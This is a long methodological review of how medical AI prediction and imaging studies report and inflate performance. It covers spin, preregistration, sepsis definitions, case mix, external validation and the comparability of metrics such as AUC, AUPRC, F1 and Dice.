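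The framework lists seven spin practices, which readers can confirm by comparing a paper's claims with its methods and results. For example, authors may call a model's performance "excellent" despite serious weaknesses in the study, or recommend routine use without external validation. In another practice, a team makes an existing model look worse by testing it on patients with a different case mix, then uses the poor result to justify building a new one.

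Andaur Navarro and colleagues also list 14 "facilitators", which are gaps in reporting, such as leaving out calibration, that force readers to make assumptions. They classify selective reporting as a facilitator because readers can't confirm it without a protocol (a plan written before the study), and few prediction-model studies publish one. They describe the usual analysis as a funnel, in which a team develops several models and reports the one that did best.

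An earlier review, *Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023), examined 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019. Of the 21 abstracts that recommended using the model in daily practice, 20 came from studies with no external validation. In addition, 74 studies with no external validation recommended clinical use in their main text. The review reports this as 56% of 133 studies; it is 49% of all 152.

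Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, applied a modified SPIN-PM to 423 medical AI papers from 2023. In 56% of the papers, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results, and 24% recommended clinical use without external validation in the same study. The fall from 49% to 24% may not be real progress, because Yuan and Tan covered all kinds of medical AI and may have judged recommendations differently.

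Some of their other counts depend heavily on judgement. One person extracted the data, and a second checked only the uncertain cases. They report that 48% of abstracts contained qualifiers that made findings sound stronger than they probably were, but one example they give is "might", which normally weakens a claim. The external validation figure is easier to check, though some of those models may have been externally validated in another paper.

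### Preregistration and its limits

In preregistration, researchers file a dated analysis plan before they run the analysis, so readers can compare the paper with the plan. With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the results whatever they are. This agreement removes much of the incentive to reach an AUC of 0.8.

Few prediction-model teams publish a protocol or register their study. *Open science practices need substantial improvement in prognostic model studies in oncology* (Collins, Whittle and colleagues, 2024) examined 46 papers from December 2022 that used machine learning to predict outcomes in cancer. Only one reported an available protocol, and only one came from a registered study. White and colleagues describe the uptake of registered reports as modest and note that researchers with protocols still sometimes make important changes to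 their analyses.

A common objection to preregistration is that researchers can't fully specify a model in advance, because they learn what suits the data by trying things. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration can work for computational research. It suggests that teams could register how they will choose a model instead of the model itself. A plan might name five methods and commit the team to the one with the highest cross-validated AUC.

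Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study in two stages. Before training, the team registers its question, outcome, predictors, metrics and plan for setting aside the test data. It can then experiment freely on the training data. Before opening the test set, it registers the finished model and any changes to the original plan. This answers much of the objection to preregistration, because the team doesn't have to commit to a model until it has finished building one.

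Six PhD students tried the procedure, with 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The students could choose from 12 outcomes, and several needed reminders to commit to their choices before training. One later preferred a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered method. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure.

However, when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six participants described steps that reused the test data, such as changing the model's settings and testing again. The trial was too small to show whether preregistration makes published scores more accurate, but it suggests that filling in a form isn't enough if researchers don't understand why they should use the test set only once.

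On the second form, the team states whether it has already accessed the test data, but outsiders usually can't verify the answer when the team holds the whole dataset. In prediction competitions, the organisers keep the correct answers for the test cases secret and score the predictions themselves. This prevents a team from training on those answers, but the organisers also need to limit submissions, because a team could otherwise still report selectively by submitting fifty models and giving only the best score.

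## Differences in task, patients and reference standard

Even if every team published every result, reviewers would struggle to compare them, because studies on the same topic often address different questions. In sepsis, for example, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and no single test confirms the diagnosis. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) collected 34 studies of sepsis prediction models, with AUCs from 0.731 to 0.982. The studies included between 142 and 2,759,529 patients, and the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 0.15% to 50%. Some studies covered only intensive care, and others covered whole hospitals.

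Two studies can look alike in a review's table and still report very different results. Aşuroğlu and Oğul used the same public database of US intensive care records, MIMIC-III, as Scherpf and colleagues. In their review, Lee and colleagues list both studies as predicting sepsis 12 hours ahead under the same definition. Aşuroğlu and Oğul reported an AUC of 0.982 on a sample of 5,154, while Scherpf and colleagues reported 0.810 on a sample of 30,000. The teams probably selected their patients differently, though better modelling or data leakage could also explain part of the gap.

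Other sepsis models predict outcomes such as death in intensive care patients who already have sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) covers 75 studies of these models.

### Outcome definition

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model against three definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 hospital visits. The model, from the health-record software company Epic, scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians didn't see the scores.

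Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, accepts fairly weak evidence of infection. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which US health authorities designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, combines organ dysfunction with older criteria for inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
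|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet its AUC was highest for SEP-1, possibly because SEP-1 relies on abnormal vital signs, which the model also receives as inputs. According to the paper's abstract, performance was highest for Sepsis-3. This is true of PPV but not of AUC, and PPV tends to be higher when a definition counts more patients as ill.

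The previous version of Epic's model used fixed coefficients, so every hospital ran the same formula. Dutta and colleagues cite four earlier tests of it. The model's AUC was 0.62 under a mixture of ASE and SEP-1, 0.63 under a definition based on SEP-1, 0.77 under Sepsis-3 and 0.83 when billing codes identified the cases. The patients also differed between these tests, so the definitions explain only part of the range in AUC.

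Reviewers also can't always rely on the name of a definition. Lee and colleagues classify 32 of their 34 studies as using Sepsis-3, including one from 2015, the year before that definition was first published. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026), a review of models for patients recovering from major abdominal surgery, found outcomes based on Sepsis-3, diagnosis codes, inflammation criteria and a proxy built from a short bedside score. Its reviewers judged no group of studies similar enough to pool.

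### When the model makes its prediction

The prediction horizon is how far ahead a model looks. In Lee and colleagues' table it ranges from 1 to 48 hours, and for four studies it is unclear. A short horizon should make the task easier, because patients show more signs of sepsis as onset approaches. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested the same models at many horizons and found that AUCs generally rose as the horizon shortened.

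Across studies, however, Lee and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.894 for prediction horizons of up to 4 hours and 0.926 for longer ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so they don't conclude that sepsis is easier to predict further ahead. Other differences between the studies probably hide the effect of the horizon.

A patient in intensive care may receive a new score every hour, so researchers also have to decide which scores to count. Do and colleagues compared three common methods:

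- Fixed horizon: take one score per patient, for example the score 6 hours before sepsis began.
- Peak score: take each patient's highest score at any time before sepsis began.
- Continuous evaluation: use every hourly score, and count an hour as positive if sepsis began within the next 6 hours.

They trained their models on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the US database, and applied them to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUC was 0.67 with continuous evaluation, similar with peak-score evaluation, and 0.61 with a fixed horizon.

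Each method also needs an end point for patients who never developed sepsis. Many teams use the end of the patient's stay. With a fixed horizon, this choice means comparing people about to develop sepsis with people about to leave intensive care, who are usually stable and easy to recognise as low-risk. Do and colleagues also gave each of these patients an end point copied from a patient with sepsis. On the US test data, this lowered the AUC by 0.14 for the fixed horizon and by 0.06 for continuous evaluation. The peak-score AUC rose by 0.04, because patients without sepsis no longer had longer records, which had given them more chances of a high score by luck.

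Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation because it resembles how a hospital would use the model. A fixed horizon is hard to interpret at the bedside, since nobody knows in advance when sepsis will begin.

A model can also score well by predicting sepsis after doctors have started to suspect it. In an earlier study, Kamran and colleagues found that the AUC of Epic's previous model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before treatment. Dutta and colleagues ran a similar check on the new version, using Sepsis-3. The AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. In their discussion, they report no significant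 loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis, which fits the result for cultures and antibiotics but not the one for lactate.

### Patients, images and lesions

The unit of analysis is whatever a study counts as one case. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.94 for SEP-1 when each hospital visit was a case, but 0.86 when each prediction was a case and the model had to identify sepsis within 8 hours.

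In imaging, a case may be a patient, a scan, a slide or a single lesion. Suppose each patient has three tissue slides, and a model detects cancer on 70% of the slides that contain it and wrongly flags 5% of healthy slides. Per slide, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity 95%. If one flagged slide is enough to flag the patient, all three slides from each ill patient contain cancer, and errors on different slides are independent, then:

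- sensitivity per patient = 1 − 0.30³ = 97%
- specificity per patient = 0.95³ = 86%

In practice, errors on slides from one patient are often related, so the change would be smaller. But a reviewer who compared 70% in one paper with 97% in another could conclude that the second model was much better, even if the two models were identical.

Reviews sometimes mix units when they report study size. *Image analysis of cutaneous melanoma histology* (2023) reports a median size of 100 "specimens or slides" across its 16 studies, with a range from 1 to 1,079. A study can't show how results vary between patients if all its images come from one specimen, however many images it tests.

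### Reference standard

Studies of the same disease can also define the correct answer differently. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning models for colorectal cancer detection* (2026) accepted either a pathological diagnosis or an expert pathologist's annotation as the reference standard. These may not be equivalent, because a diagnosis can draw on other tests and the patient's history, while an annotation may record only what one expert saw on the slide.

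Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that many medical reference standards rest on subjective judgement and that specialists often disagree. Errors in the reference standard can make a good model look worse. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 200 patients, an expert misses 5 of the 50 who are ill and labels 8 of the 150 healthy people as ill. A model that was right about every patient would flag only 45 of the expert's 53 positive cases, so its measured sensitivity would be 85%, while a model that copied all the expert's labels, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

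The reference standard can also overlap with the model's inputs, which is a form of leakage. This happens if the definition of sepsis includes antibiotic treatment and the model's inputs include antibiotic orders. In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) checked 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 for this problem and judged that 90 (59%) had kept the predictors out of the outcome definition. The other 41% includes studies that gave too little information to tell. They also judged that 118 (78%) had defined and measured the outcome the same way for every participant.

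### How case mix changes the AUC

A model's AUC can change greatly when only the healthy people in the test set change. Suppose the model's scores follow a normal distribution in both the ill and the healthy group, with the same spread, and the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart. If someone picks one person from each group at random and subtracts the healthy person's score from the ill person's, the difference has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

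AUC = Φ(d / √2)

If the controls (the people without the disease) are healthy volunteers, *d* might be 2.5, which gives an AUC of Φ(1.77) = 0.96, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Patients with similar symptoms but a different disease are harder to tell apart from those who have the disease. If they are the controls, *d* might be 1.0, which gives an AUC of Φ(0.71) = 0.76 with the same model and the same diseased patients.

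Most studies include both easy and hard controls. The overall AUC is then the average of the AUC for easy controls and the AUC for hard controls, weighted by each group's share of the controls.

| Easy controls | Hard controls | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.86 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.76 |

Specificity can fall even more steeply. With a cut-off halfway between the averages of the ill patients and the volunteers, the model flags 89% of ill patients and clears 89% of volunteers. The same cut-off clears only 40% of the hard controls, while sensitivity stays at 89% because the ill patients haven't changed.

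In Dutta and colleagues' sepsis study, about two-thirds of visits were by people whom the emergency department treated and sent home, and only 0.3% of these people had sepsis under Sepsis-3. Under that definition, the model's AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Under ASE, the AUCs were 0.85 and 0.69. A team that studied only admitted patients would therefore have reported a much lower AUC for the same model in the same hospitals.

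### Case-control designs and Crowley's comparison

Case mix is a particular concern in case-control studies because researchers choose one group known to have the disease and another known not to have it, often leaving out the uncertain patients for whom a doctor would most want help. *Machine learning for the diagnosis accuracy of bipolar disorder* (2025) included only case-control studies, but rated just five at high risk of bias for how they selected cases. If the controls are healthy volunteers, a high score is of limited use to a psychiatrist, who more often needs to know whether a depressed patient has bipolar disorder or another form of depression.

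Crowley, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Empirical assessment of bias in machine learning diagnostic test accuracy studies*, examined whether such design choices went with higher reported accuracy. They gathered 281 two-by-two tables from 114 publications, which they found through 38 meta-analyses. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

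For the earlier model with 84% sensitivity and 92% specificity, the diagnostic odds ratio is (42 × 138) / (12 × 8) = 60. A relative diagnostic odds ratio compares studies with and without a feature, and a value above 1 means that studies with the feature reported higher accuracy. The last column below shows how each ratio would change the earlier model's sensitivity if its specificity stayed at 92%.

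| Design feature | Relative diagnostic odds ratio | 95% CI | Equivalent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design not reported | 2.11 | 1.43 to 3.1 | 92% |
| Recruited participants for the test being evaluated | 1.67 | 1.08 to 2.59 | 90% |
| Case-control design | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.66 | 87% |

Higher accuracy was most clearly associated with not reporting the study design, which applied to 28% of studies. Poor reporting can't itself make a model more accurate, so it may be a sign of other weaknesses. Crowley and colleagues also list case-control design among the features associated with higher accuracy, but its confidence interval includes 1, so the data are also compatible with no difference. They found internal validation without proper safeguards in 44% of studies but don't list it among those features in their abstract.

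The estimate for case-control studies is far smaller than the effect in the case-mix calculation, where replacing hard controls with easy ones would multiply the diagnostic odds ratio by about 14, with the cut-off set halfway between the groups each time. One explanation is that "case-control" is too broad a category. Some case-control studies use hard controls, and studies with other designs can include many easy ones, as the sepsis study did. Crowley and colleagues' tables also predate most current models, so the size of these associations may have changed.

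### Internal and external validation

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six studies that reported both internal and external results. Performance was lower in the external test in all six, but the size of the drop varied widely. A prostate MRI model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and another model's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. A third model kept its sensitivity (85% and 86%) when researchers tested it on older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, as would happen if the controls were harder to classify.

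*Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) shows a larger drop. Researchers had tested 109 of its 110 models only internally. The other model had AUCs of 0.590 and 0.523 in two outside groups, the second barely better than chance. The highest internal AUC, 0.9989, came from a model that also separated healthy people from people with diabetes, which is easier than recognising prediabetes.

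In intensive care, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) found that AUCs tended to be lower on outside data, but by less than its reviewers had expected from earlier work. The reviewers suggest that AUC may be insensitive to the change. In a 2019 sepsis competition, AUCs fell only mildly at a new hospital, but a score that rewarded timely warnings fell so far that the models scored worse than making no predictions. Selection may also partly explain the smaller than expected drop in AUC, since teams have more reason to test a model elsewhere if it did well where it was developed.

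A model can perform worse on new data because the condition it detects is defined differently there, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that it had memorised its training data. The AUC of Do and colleagues' model fell from 0.84 on the US test data to 0.67 in Berlin, where the definition of sepsis was different. The Berlin records contained no microbiology results, so the team counted at least three days of antibiotics as a sign of infection. Every Berlin sepsis case met this condition, compared with only 74% of the US cases. Part of the drop may therefore have come from the change in which patients counted as sepsis cases.

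Cabitza and colleagues recommend treating results without rigorous external validation as upper bounds. This is a sensible warning, but a model can score higher elsewhere if patients with and without the condition are easier to tell apart there. Training on local data can also raise the score. Epic reported AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88 for its new sepsis model at the three health systems that supplied the original data. Dutta and colleagues got 0.89 at a fourth after retraining the model on about 250,000 visits to their own hospitals, so their result is not an external validation of a finished model.

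Reviewers often have no external validation results to use. Only 19 of the 152 studies that Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined included external validation. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found it in 3.7% of machine-learning articles published in leading medical informatics journals between 2010 and 2023. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles, abstracts and keywords for terms such as "external validation" and would have missed papers that described it in other words. Of the 239 articles they found, 232 came from the last five years of the period.

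### Language models

For large language models, "diagnostic accuracy" can refer to three different tasks: answering medical exam questions, diagnosing patients from short written cases called vignettes, or diagnosing them from real patient records.

An exam question often lists the possible answers, which raises the score. If a model can answer 60% of the questions without options and guesses the rest from five options, it will score about 68%. A vignette may offer no options, but its author has already chosen the relevant facts and usually included enough to reach a diagnosis. Real records contain irrelevant and contradictory notes, and the decisive test may be missing because nobody ordered it.

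The scoring rules can differ too. One study may require a single correct diagnosis, while another accepts the right answer anywhere in a list of five. The reference standard for an exam is the answer key, but for a real patient it may be the discharge diagnosis, which can be wrong.

Language models can also be part of a larger system. Dutta and colleagues describe newer sepsis models that use them to find signs such as confusion or suspected infection in doctors' and nurses' notes. A reviewer should compare such a system with other sepsis models that use the same definition of sepsis and prediction horizon, because a language model's exam score is a poor guide to how early the whole system will detect sepsis.

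## Why performance metrics cannot be compared directly

Two teams could test the same model on similar patients, against the same reference standard, and still publish very different numbers. Every performance metric depends on something besides the model, such as how common the disease is in the test set, where the team sets the cut-off or how it averages its results. Teams can also choose from many metrics. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, report 97 metrics in biomedical image-analysis competitions over about 15 years. According to the trade article *AI metrics taxonomy aims to standardise medical evaluation*, a 2026 list of metrics for medical AI has 207.

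### Prevalence

Suppose a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and three teams test it in groups where 50%, 5% and 1% of people have the disease.

| Metric | 50% ill | 5% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
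| Accuracy of always answering "healthy" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

PPV falls because false positives come from the healthy group, which grows as the disease becomes rarer. Among 10,000 people at 5% prevalence, the model flags 450 of the 500 who are ill and 950 of the 9,500 who are healthy, so only 450 of the 1,400 flagged people have the disease. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

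The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it also falls when prevalence falls, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence. A model that flags everyone has an F1 of 0.67 when half the patients are ill and 0.10 when 5% are. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore worse than flagging everyone at 50% prevalence, but far better at 5%.

F1 also depends on which group the team calls positive, because its formula leaves out the true negatives:

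F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For the earlier test set of 200 patients, F1 is 0.81 if having the disease is the positive class and 0.93 if being healthy is. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between predictions and correct answers, uses all four counts and doesn't change when the two classes are swapped, but it still changes with prevalence.

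Accuracy stays at 0.90 in the table only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. Otherwise it moves towards specificity as the disease becomes rarer:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, so its formula does not include prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the gullet, warns that a model with high balanced accuracy can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. At 1% prevalence, the model in the table has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and raises 11 false alarms for every correct one.

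Sensitivity and specificity don't contain prevalence either, though both can change when the case mix does.

### Operating point

Two studies can report different sensitivities from the same ROC curve because they use different cut-offs. Suppose a model's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the averages for ill and healthy people are two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.92. One team chooses a cut-off with 95% specificity and reports a sensitivity of 64%. Another team uses the same model but accepts 80% specificity, and reports a sensitivity of 88%. A reader who compares only the sensitivities could wrongly conclude that the second team has a better model.

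When two teams use different cut-offs, their ranking by accuracy can reverse as the share of ill patients changes. If half the patients are ill, the first team's accuracy is 79% and the second's is 84%, but if 5% are ill, the figures are 93% and 80%.

Stating the cut-off doesn't always solve this, because the same probability can correspond to different points on the curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. A common rule is to consider advanced surgery if the probability is at least 10%.

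ADNEX underestimated the risk in these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Van Calster's team therefore recalibrated it, adjusting the probabilities to fit the observed outcomes without changing the model's ranking of the women. This moved many women's predicted risk above 10%, and the number flagged rose from 578 to about 696.

| ADNEX at a 10% cut-off | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
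|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 score | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Both versions rank the women identically, and the second gives more accurate probabilities. However, a reviewer who saw only the specificities could conclude that the second version was much worse at recognising benign tumours.

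### What AUC does not measure

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the 10% cut-off for advanced surgery.

Calibration metrics also depend on more than the model's calibration. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort patients into groups by predicted probability and average the gaps between predicted and observed rates. The result depends on how they form the groups, and Reinke and colleagues note that in a small test set even a perfectly calibrated model will have an error well above zero.

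The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), so lower scores are better. The score depends on prevalence. A model that predicts the average risk for everyone scores 0.25 at 50% prevalence and about 0.01 at 1%. The 2024 preprint by Van Calster and colleagues gives the score at 1% prevalence as 0.09, which is the value for 10% prevalence.

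AUC also gives no weight to the consequences of errors. Missing a cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary operation, and a cut-off implies how much more. At 10%, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour they treat this way. Net benefit uses this ratio:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

In this formula, n is the number of patients and t is the cut-off. Before recalibration, ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.443. Advanced surgery for every woman would have a net benefit of 0.428, and advanced surgery for none would have a net benefit of 0. Using the model is therefore better than operating on everyone, but by much less than one might expect from an AUC of 0.911.

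Net benefit measures a model's clinical usefulness, which AUC doesn't, but reviewers can't compare it directly across studies either. Its maximum equals the prevalence, so no model can exceed 0.05 in a group where 5% are ill. Some teams divide it by the prevalence to make the maximum 1, but the penalty for false positives still depends on the proportion of healthy people in the group.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

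For rare conditions, many machine-learning researchers prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every cut-off. They usually estimate the area under it (AUPRC) with average precision, which they calculate by ranking patients from the highest score to the lowest, working out the PPV at each ill patient, and averaging those values.

Average precision depends heavily on prevalence. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two groups with identical ROC curves and an AUC of 0.934. Average precision is 0.918 in the group where 50% are positive and 0.463 in the group where 5% are. Random ranking would give about 0.50 and 0.05.

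*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) divides average precision by prevalence to show the improvement over chance. This ratio helps readers interpret a single result, but it doesn't make studies comparable. The two groups above would have ratios of 1.8 and 9.3, partly because the highest possible ratio is 2 at 50% prevalence and 20 at 5%.

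The argument for AUPRC is that AUC can be high even when most alerts are false. At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 5% makes little difference on an ROC plot but raises PPV from 8% to 15%. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier for the claim that AUPRC is more informative when classes are very unequal in size. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) uses AUPRC to choose between versions of its classifier because many abnormalities on scans are rare.

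McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to choose AUPRC. They show that the two areas differ in how much weight they give to false positives:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share of all patients flagged)

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) both depend on an average of the false positive rate, the share of healthy people flagged, with the cut-off set at each ill patient's score in turn. For AUPRC, each rate is first divided by the share of all patients flagged. Few patients score above a high cut-off, so this division gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

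Suppose a model ranks ten patients, and the two who are ill come second and sixth. Its AUC is 0.69 and its average precision is 0.42. The table shows how these metrics change if the model moves one ill patient up one place.

| Positions of the two ill patients | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 6th | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 1st and 6th | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2nd and 5th | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Two corrections to a model's ranking of patients, one near the top and one lower down, can improve AUC equally, but the one near the top raises average precision far more. Average precision therefore suits a hospital that can follow up only its highest-scoring patients. In a screening programme where missed cases cause serious harm, the ill patients with low scores matter more, however rare the disease is.

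McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which the disease is more common. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, repeatedly choosing changes that raised overall AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group. In the more realistic version, AUC fell in the 1% group. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results when the groups had similar prevalence and clearer support for the warning when prevalence differed. The team also searched over 1.5 million papers and found many that called AUPRC superior for rare outcomes but cited no source, or cited papers that hadn't argued this.

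Another objection to AUPRC, from Van Calster and colleagues, is that it doesn't directly count true negatives, although in medicine it usually matters that healthy people avoid treatment. They accept that AUC is an incomplete measure of performance but see no reason to call it misleading, because it measures only how well a model separates ill people from healthy ones.

AUC alone doesn't show how many alerts will be false, as advocates of AUPRC point out, but a PPV at the clinic's own prevalence would show this more directly than AUPRC. AUC is safer for comparing studies, because average precision is comparable only between studies with similar prevalence. Studies can also calculate the area under the precision-recall curve differently. Joining the points with straight lines gives a larger area than using steps, and Reinke and colleagues show that programs can produce different values from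 the same predictions if some scores are tied.

### Segmentation and the size of structures

In segmentation, a model outlines a structure such as a tumour, and the Dice score measures how much that outline overlaps with an expert's. It is the same as F1 with each pixel counted as a case. The same small error lowers the Dice score more for a small structure than for a large one.

Suppose the structure is a square k pixels wide, and the model draws it at the right size but one pixel too far to the right. The outlines then share k − 1 of their k columns, so:

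Dice = 1 − 1/k

| Width of the structure | Dice after a one-pixel shift |
|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 0.975 |
| 10 pixels | 0.90 |
| 4 pixels | 0.75 |

Two experts outlining a tiny lesion could easily differ by a pixel, so a Dice score of 0.75 may be as good as anyone could expect. A reviewer who compared it with 0.975 for a liver would mostly be comparing the sizes of the structures. Dice also doesn't describe the shape of an error. Reinke and colleagues show two predictions with the same Dice score but very different boundaries. The difference would matter in radiotherapy, where the boundary determines which tissue receives the dose.

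A model can also get a high pixel score while missing lesions. If a patient has one lesion of 950 pixels and two of 25 pixels each, a model that outlines only the large one finds 95% of the diseased pixels but only one of the three lesions. In one of Reinke's examples, a prediction that found all three structures had a lower Dice score than one that found a single structure.

Dice scores also depend on how a study handles scans with no tumour. If both the expert and the model leave a scan blank, Dice is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Suppose the model correctly leaves 4 of 10 scans blank and averages 0.70 on the other 6. A team that leaves out the blank scans reports 0.70, while a team that counts each as a perfect 1 reports 0.82.

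Many papers report intersection over union (IoU), which is the shared area divided by the total area the two outlines cover. For one image, IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice), so a Dice score of 0.90 is an IoU of 0.82. The formula doesn't work for averages. If two images have Dice scores of 1.0 and 0.5, their mean Dice is 0.75 and their mean IoU is 0.67, but converting the mean Dice gives 0.60.

### Averaging over classes, images and patients

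When a model chooses between several diagnoses, a team can combine the results in two ways. Micro averaging pools all the cases, so common diagnoses have the most influence on the result. Macro averaging calculates the metric for each diagnosis and gives every diagnosis equal weight.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Correctly identified | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| B | 15 | 9 | 60% |
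| C | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Micro average | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| Macro average | | | 58% |

A paper could report either the micro average, 86%, or the macro average, 58%, as the model's sensitivity. The macro average better reflects the poor results for B and C, but it is less stable. Identifying one more patient with C would raise it by almost 7 points and the micro average by only 1. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz et al., 2026) found that macro averages need more cases than micro averages for reliable confidence intervals.

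The same choice arises when some patients have more images than others. Suppose one patient has 20 images, each with a Dice score of 0.90, and four others have 5 images each, all with a score of 0.60. The average over all 40 images is 0.75. If the team averages within each patient first and then across patients, the result is 0.66, which is the better guide to how the model would do on a new patient.

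A team can also pool the pixels from all scans before calculating Dice. Suppose one scan contains a tumour of 10,000 pixels, and the model's outline is the same size and covers 95% of it. A second scan contains a tumour of 100 pixels, which the model misses completely. The average of the two Dice scores is 0.475, but pooling the pixels gives 0.945. According to Reinke and colleagues, TorchMetrics, a popular software library, pooled pixels by default, so a team could do this without realising it.

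### What studies report

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, recorded the metrics in classification and segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. The table covers the classification papers.

| Metric | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.4% |
| AUC | 54.5% |
| F1 score | 41.5% |
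| Sensitivity | 35.0% |
| PPV | 19.5% |
| Specificity | 16.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 8.9% |
| Expected calibration error | 3.3% |
| Average precision | 1.6% |

Accuracy and F1, two of the three most common metrics, depend on prevalence and the cut-off. AUC is the easiest of the common metrics to compare across studies, but nearly half of the papers didn't report it. More than half of the papers that reported sensitivity didn't report specificity. Some of them may have studied tasks with several classes, for which specificity is less useful, but a reviewer still can't tell how many false alarms accompanied the reported sensitivity.

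Segmentation papers were more consistent, with 94.8% reporting Dice and 35.8% reporting IoU. Yet studies that report Dice may still have averaged it differently. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe a review of 150 image-analysis competitions in which the rankings changed depending on which variant of a metric the organisers used.

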